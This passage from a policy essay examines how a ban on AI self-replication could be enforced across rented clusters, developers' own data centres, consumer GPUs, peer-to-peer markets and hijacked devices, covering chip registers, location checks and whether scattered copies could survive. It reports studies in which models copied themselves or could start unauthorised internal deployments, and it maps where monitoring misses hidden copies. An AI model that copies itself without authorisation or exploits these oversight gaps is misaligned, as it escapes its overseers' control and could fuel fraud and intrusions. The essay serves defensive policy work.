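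Tracing the copy to its owner would still be difficult, and the government responsible would probably deny involvement. But if every approved copy on a commercial server had to carry a signed certificate, a provider could shut down a copy without one before anyone knew which government had launched it.

A government could still hide an undeclared site. Monthly chip reports and electricity records might reveal a large one, especially if it used imported chips. They would be much less likely to reveal a few servers in a ministry basement.

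### Sovereignty and dependence on American firms

Malaysia has good reason to object to the November rule. A US agency now decides whether a Malaysian company may rent its own machines to a customer that Malaysian law allows it to serve. The company also needs an American licence to buy more chips, while an American competitor in the same city can be exempt. *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (Moroses, 2026) reports that China's government has also complained that the rule contradicts the consensus between the two countries' leaders.

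Dependence on American providers creates a similar problem for customers. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the EU, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A replication rule would give foreign companies another reason to cut off customers at short notice, and a hospital in Nairobi might have to rely on an office in Seattle to reconnect it.

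A treaty could reduce this risk by separating the emergency measure from the final decision. The provider would immediately stop the suspect workload from growing, wherever the customer was. A court or regulator in the customer's country would then hear the appeal within the same short deadline that applied to domestic customers. That court or regulator might protect a company its government favours, so other states would need the right to request an international review.

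Governments will also worry about how the records are used. A list of who rents AI chips in Malaysia would help investigators find unapproved copies, but it would also help American officials find Chinese companies to sanction. The treaty could forbid any other use of the information, though nobody could easily verify that an intelligence agency had obeyed. It would be safer for providers to keep the names, give inspectors only totals and fingerprints, and release a customer's name only after confirming an unapproved copy.

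American influence through chips may also shrink with use. Every threat to withhold them gives other countries another reason to buy Chinese chips or design their own, and a provider that doesn't need American chips can ignore American conditions. Most countries would need years to replace Nvidia, so the influence will last for now. The risk of weakening it is a reason to save it for states that refuse the common duties altogether and to leave ordinary enforcement to national law.

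Reciprocal inspections would address much of the complaint about sovereignty. Malaysia would have less reason to resent American questions about its data centres if Malaysian inspectors could make test purchases and audit records in Virginia. But the United States is unlikely to accept foreign checks on its largest companies soon, because its government rejects global control of AI outright.

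## What about computers that no provider rents out?

Provider controls don't cover computers that their owners use themselves. A company with its own AI servers has no provider account or bill for chip-hours, so outsiders would have little chance of seeing an AI system copy itself there.

Estimates of how much computing falls into this group are rough. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that about 20 million "H100 equivalents" of AI chips had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. One H100 equivalent is the peak speed of one H100 chip. Perhaps 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents were already in operation. The stock had roughly tripled within a year, so it is probably much larger now.

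### Six classes of computer

| Class | Rough size | Can it run a full copy of a capable model? | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that AI developers and cloud firms use themselves | More than 5 million H100 equivalents | Yes, including the newest models | The company's own staff |
| Government and military machines | No public total | Yes | The agency's own staff |
| Company and university servers | At most one or two million H100 equivalents | Yes, on one or more eight-chip servers | The owner's IT department |
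| Consumer chips | About 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024 alone | Small models on one good card; very large ones only on a few expensive desktops or, slowly, on many machines together | The owner |
| Peer-to-peer rental markets | No independent count | Often, while the machine stays online | The market's operator and the machine's owner |
| Hijacked machines | More than ten million devices in one known network | Rarely, unless the victim owns AI servers | The victim, internet providers and security companies |

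The figure for developers and cloud firms is a sum of estimates. According to Epoch AI, Google owned roughly 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and about half went to its cloud business. Meta owned 2.3 million and has no cloud business. The rest of Google's chips, all of Meta's and the 550,000 in xAI's two large data centres add up to about 5.4 million, or more than a quarter of everything sold. Microsoft and Amazon also keep chips for their own work, but outsiders don't know how many.

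Government machines are harder to count, because agencies keep many of them secret. One public example is El Capitan, a supercomputer that the United States uses for nuclear weapons research. It has 44,544 AI chips with 128 GB of memory each. Eight of these chips could easily hold the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples, so the whole machine has room for 5,568 copies. Nvidia's "sovereign AI" sales, which made up 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025, are a poor basis for estimating the other government machines because, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, governments promote these projects but companies mostly own them.

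The same document attributes roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power to owners it doesn't list separately. Neoclouds may own most of that quarter, which would leave an eighth or less for carmakers, banks, hospitals and universities. The estimate of one or two million comes from that share. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100 equivalents in September 2025.

Consumer chips are far more numerous but have little memory. Jon Peddie Research, a market analyst, counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024, and only the best have 24 or 32 GB. That is enough for Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself in a third of Palisade's attempts, since its weights take up 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Storing the weights at that precision might make the model less capable than the one Palisade tested. The trillion-parameter model would need at least 21 cards with 24 GB each. Researchers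 have linked home computers over the internet to run a large model, but in 2022 a 176-billion-parameter model run this way produced only about one word a second. A few desktops can hold a large model on their own. In 2025, Apple began selling one with up to 512 GB of memory, enough for a model with 671 billion parameters.

A peer-to-peer market is a website that matches people who own idle chips with people who want to rent them. Some check customers lightly or not at all. Operators publish their own machine counts, but a listed home computer may become unavailable as soon as its owner wants to play a game.

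Criminals have hijacked millions of machines. In 2025, Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a network of more than ten million infected Android devices, many of them cheap TV boxes. These devices have far too little memory for a capable model, but they could run the program of an agent-only copy. Among hijacked machines, AI servers matter most for full copies, but there are far fewer of them and they usually have an IT department watching them.

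### When the provider and the customer are the same company

A know-your-customer check requires a provider and a separate customer, so it can't be applied when Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, runs a job in a Google data centre. The other provider duties would also be much less effective, because the company would declare its maximum number of copies to itself and its own staff would decide whether to act on an alarm about their colleagues' experiment.

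According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR concluded in May 2026 that AI models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could already start small unauthorised deployments inside those companies but could not keep them hidden for long.

Outsiders probably wouldn't notice such a deployment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that DeepMind was using about 1.58 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. If outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory has one million chips or two, they won't notice a few hundred being misused. A thousandth of the central estimate would be enough to run 197 copies, each on its own server.

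OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, rent most of their computing, about 2.9 million H100 equivalents between them. Their providers learn almost nothing from an identity check on such a well-known customer and have little access to its systems. But an outside provider can switch machines off when the developer's own staff hesitate, as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face.

A contract can create or remove this outside check without any change to the hardware. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic. xAI had been the site's owner and only user, and the deal made it a provider with Anthropic as its customer. The opposite change is also likely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are interested in owning computing hardware, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's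 AI chips in 2026. A replication rule that covered only rented machines would give developers another reason to buy their own.

The duties should therefore fall on whoever operates the chips, whether or not they have customers. A developer could treat each of its teams as a customer. Every job would have an employee responsible for it, a maximum number of copies and an end date. A group outside the research teams would control the off switch and compare the list of approved jobs with what the machines were running. A developer can do this much better than a cloud company because it can read its own code, files and logs without invading a customer's privacy.

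A developer that owns its computers has less reason than a cloud company to police them well. A cloud company that suspends a suspicious workload loses a few hours' rent, whereas a developer that stops its own experiment may delay a product. Inspectors would have to test the developer's internal monitoring group, for instance by starting a harmless unapproved job and measuring how long the group takes to find it. Researchers would also object to asking permission for each copy, because developers start and stop copies of their models all day. Limiting the number of copies each project can run would be less disruptive, though an agent could still copy itself until the project reached its limit.

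Despite these difficulties, developers' own clusters should come before the other five classes, because they hold the newest weights right next to the chips that can run them. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 per cent of all AI computing in early 2024 and 71 per cent by the end of 2025. This concentration makes enforcement easier in one respect, since governments could bring most of the world's AI chips under a rule for operators by dealing with five firms.

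### Capable models on smaller machines

Computers that no provider rents out become more useful to a replica even when nobody buys new ones, because developers keep fitting the same abilities into fewer parameters. In Palisade's trials, Qwen3.6-27B did better than the older and larger Qwen3.5-122B. At 4 bits per parameter, the older model takes up 61 GB, too much for any single consumer graphics card, while the newer one fits on many of them. The comparison slightly exaggerates the trend because the larger model uses only some of its parameters for each word, though all of them still had to be held in memory.

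Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University estimated in 2025 that the number of parameters a model needs to reach a given test score halves about every three and a half months. On that trend, abilities that need 500 GB of memory today would fit into 24 GB after about 15 months, or about 31 months at half the speed.

These figures are probably optimistic for anyone hoping to run a replica at home. Xiao's team relied on standard tests, and a small model can do well on those partly because its developer trained it on similar questions. Keeping a server running for weeks is a different kind of work, and the model also needs memory for the notes and results it accumulates.

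Shrinking models matters for home computers mainly because some developers release their weights. AISI estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. With the time needed to shrink models added, an ability that first appears in a large closed model might reach a good graphics card between a year and a half and a little over three years later. Anthropic estimated in October that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026, which would be much sooner, but that estimate rests on simplified tests.

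Unless governments agree to restrict the publication of new weights, provider controls will gradually cover a smaller share of the machines that can run a model with a given ability. The controls will remain effective longest for the newest and largest models.

### Checking buyers and registering chips

Proposals for self-hosted computers mostly start with the chip, since there is no rental contract to regulate. Before delivering AI chips, a seller could check the buyer's identity, as a cloud company would, and ask where the chips will be installed. These checks are manageable for data-centre chips because most buyers are companies that place large orders. They make little sense for graphics cards, which shops sell by the million to gamers.

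Smuggling suggests how much seller checks can miss. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. Even the lower figure would fill 37,500 eight-chip servers. The law already barred these sellers from supplying forbidden buyers, but some had a strong financial incentive not to ask who was buying.

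Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes one disputed case. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, linked Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has "counted every one" of the chips there. An independent record of where the chips went would have helped settle the dispute.

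A chip register would list each chip's location and user, and the owner would have to update the entry whenever the chip changed hands. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends monitoring shipments and tracking inventories of AI chips, mainly to keep the chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. It also recommends that governments verify that owners decommission obsolete chips.

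Decommissioning matters even more for replication. A chip that is too slow to train a leading model can still run a trained one if it has enough memory. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, came in a version with 80 GB, as much as the H100. Data centres will replace millions of such chips over the next few years. If a register stopped covering these chips when they left the data centre, it would miss the second-hand hardware that suits a small budget.

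A register would help enforce a replication ban mainly because investigators would know whom to call. If a hospital's servers began attacking other computers, investigators could reach the hospital within minutes and ask it to disconnect the machines. The register wouldn't reveal a copy that did nothing to attract attention. It would also tempt thieves, so it should leave out consumer cards, which mostly belong to private individuals.

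Registering chips that are already in use depends on owners coming forward. Governments could encourage this by making registration a condition of repairs, software support or resale. Most companies and universities would probably comply. Smugglers would not, but if investigators later found an unregistered chip, they would have a reason to ask questions.

### Checking where a chip is

An owner can give a false address, so the US Congress has been considering ways to verify a chip's location. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. Congress still had to pass that act, as it has every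 year for half a century.

The bill leaves the choice of method open. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists site inspections, company statements and "ping-based" signals. In a ping-based check, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The reply also needs a digital signature that only that chip can produce, or another machine could answer in its place.

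The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, though they never put this in writing. On 30 November, Nvidia took a public step in that direction by announcing that neoclouds outside the United States must install Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is only about a fifth of the number that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, owned a year earlier.

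The law would take effect slowly. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a lay reading of the text that a House committee passed in March, Rehman (2026) points out that the basic requirement would begin up to a year after the act became law. Stronger mechanisms might take about four years. Rehman also objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise visits, so an owner could move chips before inspectors came. Eastland reports only minimal changes to the bill since then, which suggests that these problems remain.

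The bill and Nvidia's software could cover some chips that are already in use. The March text applies to chips that are "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", so a chip already in Malaysia would presumably need a mechanism if it changed hands there. The software can also run on existing machines. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that it works on the H100's generation and the two after it, but that only the two newer generations support a cryptographic check that the hardware is genuine. Older chips such as the A100 aren't listed as supported. Neither the bill nor Nvidia's requirement covers a company that installs its own chips in Texas.

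Even perfect location data would rarely expose a replica. If an agent at a bank in Frankfurt started an unapproved copy of itself on the bank's own servers, every location check would correctly place the chips in Frankfurt. Location checks help enforce a replication ban mainly because they keep a register accurate and can reveal a hidden site.

Another function of the same software may help more. According to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, it also records how busy the chips and their memory are and shows this to the operator. A university could use it to notice that chips it thought were idle had been running a model all weekend. Jacobs also notes that the software cannot switch a chip off, a limit Nvidia chose to answer fears of a hidden kill switch. A remote off switch would help stop a replica, but anyone who stole access to it could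 also shut down hospitals and banks.

### Duties on peer-to-peer markets

Peer-to-peer markets are the easiest of these classes to bring under the existing strategy, because they already have customers, accounts and payments. A law could treat the company running the website as a compute provider, with the same duties as any other. It should exempt the individual owners, since a student renting out a gaming computer, for example, could not realistically meet those duties.

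The rule would cover a chip of any age while its owner offered it for rent. It would be weaker against markets that run as shared software and that no company operates, because a regulator would have nobody to fine. Owners and customers could also arrange rentals privately. These deals would take longer to find and be less convenient, which would probably discourage many casual users but not a determined one.

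| Remedy | What it could cover | What it does about chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by chip sellers | New data-centre chips | Nothing until somebody resells them |
| Chip register | Data-centre chips in companies, universities and developers' clusters | Includes them if their owners come forward |
| Location verification | Exported data-centre chips | Works on fairly recent ones if the owner installs the software, or when they change hands abroad |
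| Duties on peer-to-peer markets | Any machine that its owner offers for rent | Covers them fully while they are on the market |

None of these measures does much about hijacked machines or private owners who run an agent at home. For hijacked devices, governments have to rely on ordinary computer security, such as requiring updates for TV boxes and having internet providers warn customers whose devices are infected. A person who runs a replica on their own graphics card would break the ban, but the police would usually find out only after the replica had harmed someone.

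### Would copies on scattered machines matter?

Some AI safety researchers think this gap is fairly unimportant. They expect copies on scattered machines to fall behind, because the copies would have to improve as quickly as the leading developers' models with a tiny fraction of the computing power. They also expect the copies to become easier to find and shut down the more work they do. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly expect power in rivalries between states to depend on how capable AI systems are and how many chips there are to run them.

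Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes took the opposite view for METR in 2024. They found no decisive barrier to a large population of self-copying AI systems. They thought the authorities would struggle to shut down most of the copies if they were spread over many small hidden clusters. Others who share this view point out that many chips are untracked and that police have struggled to eliminate hacker groups completely.

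The imbalance is clearly large. Suppose the copies obtained a thousandth of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, or about 16,000 H100 equivalents. OpenAI alone had more than a hundred times as much. If the world's stock kept tripling every year and the copies got none of the new chips, their share would fall to about 1/9,000 in two years.

But 16,000 H100s would fill 2,000 servers. At the load in the call-centre consultancy's test, at least 48 agents per server, they could support 96,000 agents. Those agents couldn't compete with a leading developer in research, but they could commit a great deal of fraud or break into poorly defended companies that have no AI laboratory to protect them. Scattered copies are unlikely to overtake lawful users, who have much more computing power, but they could still do harm unless lawful users use some of their resources for defence.

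The case for a lasting population has weak points too. Copies would have to earn or steal enough money and avoid mistakes for months, but AISI found that staying on a machine was one of the models' weaker skills. Large models also leave physical traces. Epoch AI estimates that each H100 draws almost 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so an eight-chip machine draws about 12 kilowatts day and night. An office building could supply that, but someone would have to pay the electricity bill, and someone would probably have to install and repair the server.

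Survival depends a good deal on whether the groups of copies are independent. If each of *n* groups has a chance *s* of lasting a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. With 100 groups and a 5 per cent chance each, that is 99.4 per cent, so the authorities could destroy nearly all the groups and still leave some running. The formula assumes that finding one group doesn't help investigators find the next. But copies with the same weights would probably behave similarly and make the same mistakes, so investigators who had caught one would know what to look for. The real chance that any group survives could therefore be much lower.

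The argument that lawful users will stay ahead also depends on policy. If governments agreed to slow AI development because it had become too dangerous, the leading companies would stop pulling away while the scattered copies kept trying to improve. Those governments could probably also agree to restrict chips more tightly, which would limit the copies' growth but might not eliminate them.

Both sides are mostly arguing about copies in basements, small offices and hijacked servers. A copy inside a leading developer's own cluster would have the newest weights and access to far more computing power, so its disadvantage against lawful users would be much smaller. The argument that copies would be short of computing power therefore gives little reason to relax the controls on those clusters.
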